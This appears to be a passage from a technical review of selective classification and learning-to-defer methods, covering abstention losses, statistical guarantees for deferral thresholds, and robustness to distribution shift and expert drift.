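A fairer test of a learned score is to compare it with the softmax confidence of the same jointly trained network. Mishra and colleagues did this for SelectiveNet and for Deep Gamblers, a method that adds an abstention output s_D and minimises

−log(o · s_y + s_D)

The constant o controls how readily the network abstains. If o is above 1, moving any probability from abstention (s_D) to the correct class (s_y) lowers the loss. A network that fits every training example would therefore assign no probability to abstention on those examples, and training would not teach it when to abstain.

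The table shows error rates on the test images that the system answered. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Coverage | SelectiveNet, learned score | SelectiveNet, softmax | Deep Gamblers, learned score | Deep Gamblers, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 17.66% | 16.40% | 19.33% | 17.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 10.38% | 4.18% | 13.54% | 4.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 9.00% | 1.10% | 9.50% | 1.10% |
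| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 16.27% | 15.69% | 19.33% | 15.41% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 5.51% | 4.51% | 18.85% | 6.17% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10% | 4.00% | 0.20% | 17.53% | 2.00% |
| Stanford Cars | 90% | 34.28% | 34.16% | 33.44% | 34.22% |
| Stanford Cars | 50% | 15.53% | 15.43% | 21.76% | 14.42% |
| Stanford Cars | 10% | 6.03% | 6.03% | 15.55% | 7.34% |

On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence cut the error rate at 50% coverage by more than half for both methods. On ImageNet-100, using the Deep Gamblers score to defer half of the images lowered the error rate only from 20.78% to 18.85%. On Stanford Cars, however, SelectiveNet's learned score was about as good as its softmax confidence.

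Mishra and colleagues attribute the poor scores to overfitting, and they report signs of it in the training curves for Deep Gamblers. The results fit this explanation, since the learned scores did worst at low coverage, where the system answers only the cases with the highest scores. But softmax confidence came from the same network and the same training images, so overfitting alone can't explain why the learned scores were worse. Perhaps the softmax still spreads probability across classes on ambiguous new images, while the selection head learned little because its training examples all had low losses. Results on training images would help test this.

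Their remedy, the SYNC loss, trains SelectiveNet's score to match the softmax confidence. It adds the term

μ · (g − s_max^γ)²

where s_max is the softmax confidence, and μ and γ are constants. On CIFAR-100 at 50% coverage, the learned score's error rate fell from 10.38% to 3.96%. Most of this gain was available without the new loss, because SelectiveNet's own softmax confidence already gave 4.18%. On ImageNet-100, the new loss did clearly better, with 3.25% compared with 4.51%.

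The remedy is sensitive to γ. At 60% coverage on CIFAR-100, selecting cases by the learned score gave an error rate of 6.22% with γ = 0.5 but 12.83% with γ = 2.5, worse than the original SelectiveNet's 10.93%. A team that already has a jointly trained network could first compare its learned score with its softmax confidence on new cases, without retraining.

### Self-adaptive training

Another approach is to keep the network from memorising its training labels. In *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), Huang, Zhang and Zhang gradually replace the labels with the network's own predictions. Each example has a target t for its labelled class, which starts at 1. In the default settings, t stays fixed for the first 60 passes through the data and then changes after each pass:

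t ← 0.9 · t + 0.1 · s_y

The version for selective classification adds an abstention output and minimises

−t · log s_y − (1 − t) · log s_D

For a given t, the loss is smallest when s_y = t and s_D = 1 − t, so the target for the abstention output depends on how uncertain the network has been about that example. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.3 for ten passes, t falls to about 0.54 and the abstention target rises to 0.46. The updates have to begin before the network memorises the label, because once it gives the label a probability of 1, t stays at 1 and the abstention target stays at zero.

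Huang and colleagues showed that self-adaptive training can limit memorisation. When they corrupted 40% of the CIFAR-10 training data, an ordinary network still reached almost perfect training accuracy, but with self-adaptive training, accuracy levelled off near the share of uncorrupted examples. They used the version without an abstention output.

For selective classification, they compared error rates with those in earlier papers:

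| Dataset | Coverage | Self-adaptive | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | Softmax, ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 6.05% | 6.12% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 1.93% | 2.19% | 2.43% | 2.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 0.34% | 0.43% | 0.32% | 0.42% |
| Cats and dogs | 100% | 3.01% | 2.93% | 3.58% | 3.58% |
| Cats and dogs | 90% | 0.59% | 0.59% | 0.93% | 1.10% |
| Cats and dogs | 80% | 0.15% | 0.46% | 0.35% | 0.68% |

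Self-adaptive training was best or close to best throughout, but some of the differences are based on very few errors. At 80% coverage on 5,000 cat and dog photographs, it made about 6 errors per run, compared with 14 for SelectiveNet. Its classifier was also more accurate than SelectiveNet's before any deferral. Huang and colleagues did not test their own network's softmax confidence, so the results don't show whether its abstention output was a better score than that confidence.

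Deep Gamblers also did well in this comparison, though it failed on ImageNet-100. Its loss does not always produce a bad score, so the dataset or training settings must matter too.

### When the loss makes the classifier underfit

A joint loss can also stop the classifier from learning its training data. Narasimhan and colleagues found this when they added a fixed deferral cost c to Mozannar and Sontag's loss. In its simplest form, the loss becomes

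−log s_y − c · Σ_k log s_k − [expert right] · log s_D

The new middle term rewards every class, including the wrong ones. This has the same effect as label smoothing, a technique that deliberately gives some weight to wrong classes during training. If the true class is certain and the expert is always wrong, the best outputs with L classes are (1 + c)/(1 + Lc) for the true class and c/(1 + Lc) for each of the others. With c = 0.1, they are:

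| Number of classes | True class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

The true class still has the highest output, but with many classes its lead is so small that a network trained on limited data can easily confuse it with another class. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-100 with a larger network as the expert. As c rose, the classifier's accuracy fell even on its training images. The original form of the loss avoids the extra term only on examples where the expert is right.

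An underfitted classifier makes many mistakes even on its training data, so training accuracy distinguishes underfitting from overfitting. Held-out data would not fix underfitting, because the loss would still push the classifier's outputs closer together.

Narasimhan and colleagues propose two corrections. One is to train the network with c = 0 and include the cost only when it makes decisions. The network estimates the class probabilities and the expert's chance of error, ε, and the system defers when

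1 − (highest class probability) ≥ ε + c

Developers can then change c without retraining. But if the network has overfitted, its highest class probability will be too high on new cases, and the system will defer too rarely. The other correction, mentioned earlier, trains only the "defer" output of a frozen classifier.

With several experts, the classifier can underfit even when deferral costs nothing. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, study the standard extension of the loss, which adds a −log term for every expert who was right. The ideal output for class k becomes

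η_k / (1 + sum of the experts' accuracies)

Suppose the two most likely classes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. With one expert who is right 75% of the time, the model's outputs for them are 0.46 and 0.06. With ten such experts, the outputs are 0.094 and 0.012. In an ImageNet experiment, Liu and colleagues kept adding experts on different groups of dog breeds. The accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell, although the extra experts should have made the system more accurate.

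Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only the expert with the highest current score among those who were right on an example. The sum in the denominator is then never more than 1. However, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that PiCCE lowers the scores of all the other experts who were right. As a result, an expert with a small early lead can stay ahead, and the network may never learn to use a rare specialist.

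Montreuil and colleagues instead use a loss that gives the classes their own softmax and each expert a separate output between 0 and 1, so adding an expert no longer shrinks the class outputs. On Fashion-MNIST, this loss beat the standard one in all 36 matched comparisons. However, the network can still memorise the training examples. If it fit them all, it would put 1 on each true class, and no expert could score higher.

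### Training in two stages

In two-stage training, developers first train the classifier, then freeze it and fit the deferral rule to it, as with the separate deferral models described earlier. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) calls this setting crucial in applications and develops losses for the second stage. Because the deferral loss cannot change the classifier, it cannot make the classifier underfit.

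Separating the stages does not prevent overfitting if both use the same examples. The second correction from Narasimhan and colleagues trains a deferral score r, with r > 0 meaning "defer", by minimising

[classifier wrong] · φ(r) + ([expert wrong] + c) · φ(−r)

where φ(r) falls as r rises. If the frozen classifier is right on every training example, the first term is always zero. With c above zero, the loss then pushes r down everywhere, and the system learns never to defer. Two-stage training does make it possible to use held-out data or cross-fitted labels in the second stage.

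### What consistency theorems guarantee

Many papers on joint and two-stage losses prove that their loss is consistent. The basic version, Bayes-consistency, means that the function with the smallest average loss over the whole population also makes the best possible deferral decisions. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for their loss when minimizing over essentially all functions.

Mao proves stronger results, called H-consistency bounds, for several families of losses. These bounds apply to a restricted set of functions H, such as the networks that developers can train. They limit how much a function's deferral error can exceed the lowest in H, given how much its average loss exceeds the smallest possible, with an adjustment for the limits of H. A loss has another property, realizable consistency, if minimising it leads to an error-free system whenever some classifier and deferral rule in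 H make no errors together. Mao notes that Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this property, so minimising it can miss an error-free solution even without overfitting.

These theorems concern average losses over the population, while training minimises the average over a sample. In the blurred-photograph example, the ideal outputs have an average loss of about 1.99 with natural logarithms. A network that fits every training example has a loss of 2 · ln 2 ≈ 1.39 when the specialist was right and zero otherwise, for an average of about 1.25. Its training loss is lower than that of the ideal outputs because it has memorised the true classes and the specialist's mistakes, which it cannot do for new photographs. This is compatible with the loss being consistent, because the theorems do not apply to a minimum reached on the training sample.

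Narasimhan and colleagues make the same distinction for underfitting: the ideal outputs lead to the right decisions, but a network may be unable to learn them from a finite sample.

Mozannar and Sontag also prove a bound for finite samples. It covers two-class problems and applies to the classifier and deferral rule that make the fewest errors on the training sample, not to a network trained with their loss. The bound grows with the capacity of both models, and it is too loose to be useful for a network that can fit any set of labels. One of its terms measures the deferral rule's capacity on only n · P(expert wrong)/2 examples, where n is the size of the training sample. If n is 10,000 and the expert is wrong on 5% of the examples, the term uses a sample size of 250.

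## Setting the threshold on fresh data, and what the guarantees cover

The remedies so far change the deferral model or how developers train it. It takes less work to keep the model as it is and adjust only its threshold, using cases that neither the classifier nor the deferral model has learned from. If these cases are labelled, developers can also get an upper limit on the error rate that holds with a stated probability.

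### Reaching a target coverage

In their SelectiveNet paper, Geifman and El-Yaniv correct the coverage misses from training-set thresholds by taking the same quantile of the deferral scores on n fresh, unlabelled cases instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true coverage is then within ε of the target, where

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For δ = 0.05, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.4 with 10,000. A margin of one point takes about 18,400 cases.

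The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. (The printed formula is missing a minus sign in the exponent.) Strictly, Hoeffding's inequality applies to a threshold fixed before seeing the data, and this one is chosen using the data. The formula still holds because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same margin for all thresholds at once.

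The margin is also conservative because it has to hold for every target, including those near 50%, where coverage is hardest to measure. With a 90% target and 1,000 cases, there is a 95% chance that the true coverage will be within about two percentage points of the target.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

For a target risk, start with a single threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the classifier answers m of the fresh labelled cases and gets e of them wrong. The upper limit b on its true error rate is the solution of

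Σ C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ, summed over j = 0, …, e

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. The left side is the chance of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. Statisticians call b the Clopper–Pearson bound. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ, so

b = 1 − δ^(1/m)

If the classifier answers 300 fresh cases without an error, its error rate is at most about 1% with 95% confidence. One error would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

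Developers usually want to search for the lowest threshold that meets the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv call their procedure for this Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR):

1. Sort the n fresh labelled cases by deferral score.
2. Put the threshold at the middle case and count the errors among the cases at or above it.
3. Compute b with δ/k in place of δ, where k is log₂ n rounded up.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to the middle of the remaining range. Otherwise, raise it.
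5. After k rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

Dividing δ by k is meant to keep the total chance of a false pass over k looks at or below δ.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 fresh photographs with the same mix as before: 800 sharp ones with 20 errors and 200 blurred ones with 80. The target risk is 5% and δ is 0.05, so k is 10. If the deferral model ranks the sharp photographs higher, the search begins like this:

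| Look | Photographs answered | Errors | Measured error rate | Bound | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 4.8% | lower |
| 2 | 750 | 19 | 2.5% | 4.4% | lower |
| 3 | 875 | 50 | 5.7% | 8.0% | higher |

Coverage settles at about 81% over the remaining looks. A hospital that knew the true error rates could answer about 86% of cases within the limit, so the guarantee lowers coverage by about five points.

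The proof sketch for SGR treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search chooses later ones using the results of earlier checks. The target still holds if lowering the threshold never lowers the true error rate. In that case, once an acceptable threshold fails the check, the search only moves higher, where every threshold is acceptable. It can therefore reach a bad threshold by only one path, with at most k checks on it. If the ranking is poor, lowering the threshold can lower the error rate, and the correction may then be too small.

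It is safer to correct for every candidate threshold, as *SIFT* (2026) does in a method for checking the reasoning of language models. The price is a need for more cases. To establish an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the classifier must answer this many fresh cases without an error:

| Thresholds corrected for | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 299 |
| 10 looks | 528 |
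| 20 candidates | 597 |
| 1,000 candidates | 986 |

Another option, described in MAPIE's software guide *Split Fixed Sequence Testing for Precision Control under Multiple Testing*, is to learn a promising order for the candidate thresholds on separate data, then test them in that order. The certificate in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) also accounts for choosing from a fixed grid, and it includes a lower bound on coverage.

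### The original tests of the procedure

In their tests on halved validation sets, Geifman and El-Yaniv used δ = 0.001. Some of their results, using softmax confidence as the score, were:

| Dataset | Target risk | Error rate when setting the threshold | Error rate on test half | Coverage on test half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.54% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
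| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 4.25% | 4.13% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.62% | 4.74% | 48.8% |

The test error rate was below the target in all 38 settings they reported, though many of these settings shared the same images.

The reported bounds look too tight for the stated confidence. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the classifier answered about 3,911 images and made 31 errors, and the reported bound was 0.99%. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.99% would make 31 or fewer errors about one time in eight, but 99.9% confidence allows at most one time in a thousand. With 13 looks and δ = 0.001, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. The thresholds worked well on new images, but a real 99.9% guarantee of 1% risk would have required lower coverage.

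### Why the same calculation fails on training data

The binomial bound accounts for randomness in which cases were sampled. It assumes that the classifier is as likely to be wrong on these cases as on new ones, which is false for the classifier's training data.

In the running example, the classifier got 10 of its 8,000 sharp training photographs wrong. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.21% with 95% confidence, but the error rate on new sharp photographs is 2.5%, about 12 times as high. If the classifier had memorised all 10,000 training photographs, the limit would be 0.03%, however many new ones it got wrong. Adding more training photographs would only bring the limit closer to the training error rate.

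The deferral model's own training data is unsuitable too. If the model has memorised the classifier's errors there, it will defer them all, and the bound is again close to zero.

### What a safety margin costs

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often thresholds with and without a safety margin break their risk limit. In simulations, they set each threshold on 200 fresh cases, tested it on 5,000 more and repeated this 100 times. The rules with a margin corrected for all 200 candidate thresholds and allowed a 10% chance of failure. These are the results when 10% of all cases were errors:

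| Rule | Coverage, 5% limit | Limit broken | Coverage, 10% limit | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error rate, no margin | 84.7% | 49% | 98.2% | 9% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 0.8% | 0% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Hoeffding bound | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With more errors among the cases, the rule without a margin broke the 5% limit in up to 73% of trials.

The Clopper–Pearson rule was safe but left almost no coverage at the 5% limit, because 200 cases are too few. Even a perfect deferral score would need 149 answered cases without an error, or 1,520 with the Hoeffding bound, so the type of bound matters a great deal when the limit is strict. No rule with a margin failed in 2,700 simulated runs, although up to 10% were allowed to fail, so the correction for every candidate was probably stricter than necessary.

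*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out that the precision of the error estimate depends on the number of answered cases, not the size of the fresh sample. If the classifier answers only 100 of 1,000 fresh cases and gets them all right, the upper limit on its error rate for answered cases is still about 3%.

Zhou and Wang also tried real scores for detecting faulty machines from their sound. The scores ranked cases poorly, with an AUC of 60% to 65%, and half of the recordings counted as errors. At limits of 20% or lower, the rules with a margin deferred almost everything, because no threshold on such a score separates enough right answers from wrong ones.

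### Results on 44 datasets

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* gives the broadest test of thresholds set on separate data. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 10% for setting the threshold, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They also used the threshold-setting data to tune the methods, so that data was not completely fresh.

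Coverage misses were mostly small. On two-class problems, the methods met or exceeded the target coverage in 40% to 57% of tests. An unbiased threshold should do so about half the time. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the best method met the target 89% of the time, and with a tolerance of five points, two methods always did. Misses of more than ten points were rare. On problems with more classes, all but two methods always came within five points of the target.

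SCROSS cross-fits its threshold instead of holding out data. With more than two classes, it was among the best methods, reaching the exact target in about 75% of tests. On two-class problems it reached the exact target more often than any other method, at 57%, but it was one of the two worst once the study allowed for small misses. The study counted only shortfalls, so answering too many cases did not hurt a method's score. SCROSS may have reached 75% by answering too many, because a cross-fitted threshold can be too low for the final classifier.

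To compare error rates across datasets, the study divided each method's selective risk by the error rate of always predicting the most common class. Lower values are better.

| Problem | Method | 99% target coverage | 70% target coverage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | Softmax, averaged over networks | 0.485 | 0.365 | 25% |
| Two classes | Softmax, one network | 0.488 | 0.363 | 26% |
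| Two classes | REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 3% |
| Two classes | Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | 8% |
| More classes | Softmax, averaged over networks | 0.182 | 0.117 | 36% |
| More classes | Softmax, one network | 0.197 | 0.127 | 36% |
| More classes | SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 | 14% |
| More classes | REG | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0% |

Softmax confidence and its averaged version did best, and the learned scores REG and SELE were among the worst. REG and SELE did worse partly because their classifier was weaker, having been trained on only half of the data. The effect of the weaker classifier is visible at 99% coverage, where the score hardly matters. The last column is more informative about how well the scores rank cases. On problems with more than two classes, deferring 30% of cases by REG's score brought no improvement, even though its threshold was set on separate data.

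Most differences between methods were not statistically significant. The study also trained each method on a single split of each dataset and resampled only the test cases, so it did not measure how much the results vary between splits.

Pugnana and colleagues then applied SGR to 16 of the methods, again with δ = 0.001. Their strictest target was a tenth of the error rate of always predicting the most common class. At that target, SCROSS classified 56% of cases on average and the averaged softmax 48%. REG classified about 40 percentage points fewer than SCROSS, and its error rate was about three times the target on average.

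A method with a 99.9% guarantee should almost never miss its target by that much. A likely explanation is that when no threshold passes the check, SGR still returns one, along with a bound above the target. For example, with 500 labelled cases and a 3% target, a threshold could pass only if the classifier answered at least 299 cases without error, or more if it got any wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that a badly skewed score can leave the bound far from the target. Developers therefore have to check the returned bound and defer every case if it is above the target.

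### Attaching uncertainty to the deferral decision

A threshold gives a definite decision even when the deferral model is very uncertain. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) uses conformal prediction to let the model express this uncertainty. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, a property that *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) calls validity. For deferral, the set can contain "defer", "keep" or both.

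A simple version, which may differ from theirs, labels each photograph by whether the classifier is right or wrong about it. Suppose the deferral model gives each photograph a probability for each label.

1. On 99 fresh labelled photographs, record the probability the model gave to the label that turned out to be true.
2. Take the tenth lowest of these values, say 0.25.
3. For a new photograph, include every label with a probability of at least 0.25.

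A photograph with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the single label "right". One with 0.7 and 0.3 gets both labels, so the decision is uncertain. The new photograph is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its set of labels leaves out the true label at most 10% of the time.

Fang and Nalisnick tested their method on tasks from image classification to hate speech detection and reported safer decisions. In an earlier workshop version, they used the sets for abstention and for consensus prediction on CIFAR-10.

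The 10% limit on errors is an average over all cases. Suppose 60% of photographs get both labels and 40% get one. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all the mistakes fall on the other 40%, where the error rate can be as high as 10/40, or 25%. A hospital that acts only on the photographs with one label needs to know this error rate rather than the overall average. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) corrects earlier analyses of the error rate in this two-label setting.

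Conformal prediction can also replace the learned deferral model. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), the system builds a set of possible classes around the classifier's answer and accepts the answer if the set contains only one class. Otherwise, it chooses an expert using records of which classes each expert confuses. There is no deferral network to overfit, but the accuracy of the accepted answers still depends on how well the classifier's scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

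### Reusing the fresh cases

Each certificate adds to the total chance of failure. If a hospital tests 20 deferral models on the same fresh photographs, a false pass becomes more likely, just as it does when developers try 20 thresholds. Dividing δ, the permitted chance of failure, by 20 corrects for this if the hospital chose all 20 models beforehand. Geifman and El-Yaniv did not make this correction for the several targets they tried on each dataset, but they note that it would be easy to add.

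The division doesn't work if the hospital looks at the errors on its fresh photographs, retrains the deferral model to avoid those errors and tests it on the same photographs again. The retraining has turned those photographs into training data, so the hospital needs new ones for the test.

### When the cases change

The guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the fresh sample. In another simulation, Zhou and Wang created six groups with different error rates and scores. Thresholds based on the Clopper–Pearson bound broke a 10% limit in none of 100 trials when they mixed all the groups in both samples, but in 27% of trials when they set the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three.

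In the machine-sound data, with one of the scores, 63% of the runs that tested on valves broke the 40% limit, and no other runs did. Zhou and Wang tried setting a threshold for each known group and using the strictest. In the simulation, this cut the failure rate from 27% to 1%, but it also cut coverage from 62% to 2%. The method also gives no guarantee for a group missing from the fresh sample.

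Pugnana and colleagues tested deferral methods on images of random pixels, which a good system should always defer. With thresholds set for 99% coverage, the averaged softmax answered about 70% of them. The best method, which measured disagreement between networks, answered 46%.

In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) train the deferral model on artificially altered data to prepare for such changes. They want the classifier's stated probabilities to be accurate on the cases it answers. The method reduced calibration error on several tasks, but they caution that it may not do so under other kinds of change.

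A guarantee can also hold for the whole population and fail for a group within it. Only about 3% of the photographs in the glaucoma study showed the disease, so a classifier that always answers "no glaucoma" could pass a 5% error limit at full coverage and miss every case. Coverage can also differ between classes. On seven datasets with a rare class, 11 of the 18 benchmarked methods answered so few rare cases at a 70% coverage target that the rare class's share of answered cases was less than half its share of the data, which means they answered under 35% of the rare cases.

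Developers can monitor coverage without labels by counting deferrals. At 90% coverage and 1,000 cases a day, there should usually be about 80 to 120 deferrals, so 150 would be a warning. To monitor the error rate, they need a specialist to label a random sample of the accepted answers.

### When the expert changes

Guarantees on coverage and selective risk don't depend on the expert. If the expert gets worse, coverage and selective risk stay the same, but the whole system makes more mistakes and the deferral rule may no longer be right. Suppose asking a specialist carries a penalty of 0.05 and the classifier is right on a photograph with probability 0.82. A specialist who is right with probability 0.90 should get the case, because the gain of 0.08 is larger than the penalty. If fatigue lowers the specialist's probability to 0.80, the classifier should answer.

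Changes of this size do happen. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues compared ordinary joint training, which ignores time, with two alternatives. One has a separate "defer" output for each position in a sequence of cases. The other is a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and receives feedback on whether the expert's last checked answer was right. On CIFAR-10, the simulated experts' accuracy followed that of three real annotators over sequences of 50 images. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

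| Annotator | Ordinary joint training | Separate outputs | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% |
| 1004 | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% |
| 54 | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% |

With the annotators' actual answers, the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. On chest X-rays, the average AUC rose from 79.2% to 83.7%, but Mou and colleagues exaggerated the simulated drift to make the methods easier to tell apart.

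Most of the gain came from learning when the expert tends to get worse. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. The feedback helped more when the expert departed from the pattern in the training data. It added 0.58 points during a temporary 15-point drop in one annotator's accuracy. But the system gets feedback only on deferred cases, so if it has stopped deferring to a tired specialist, it can't detect when the specialist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.
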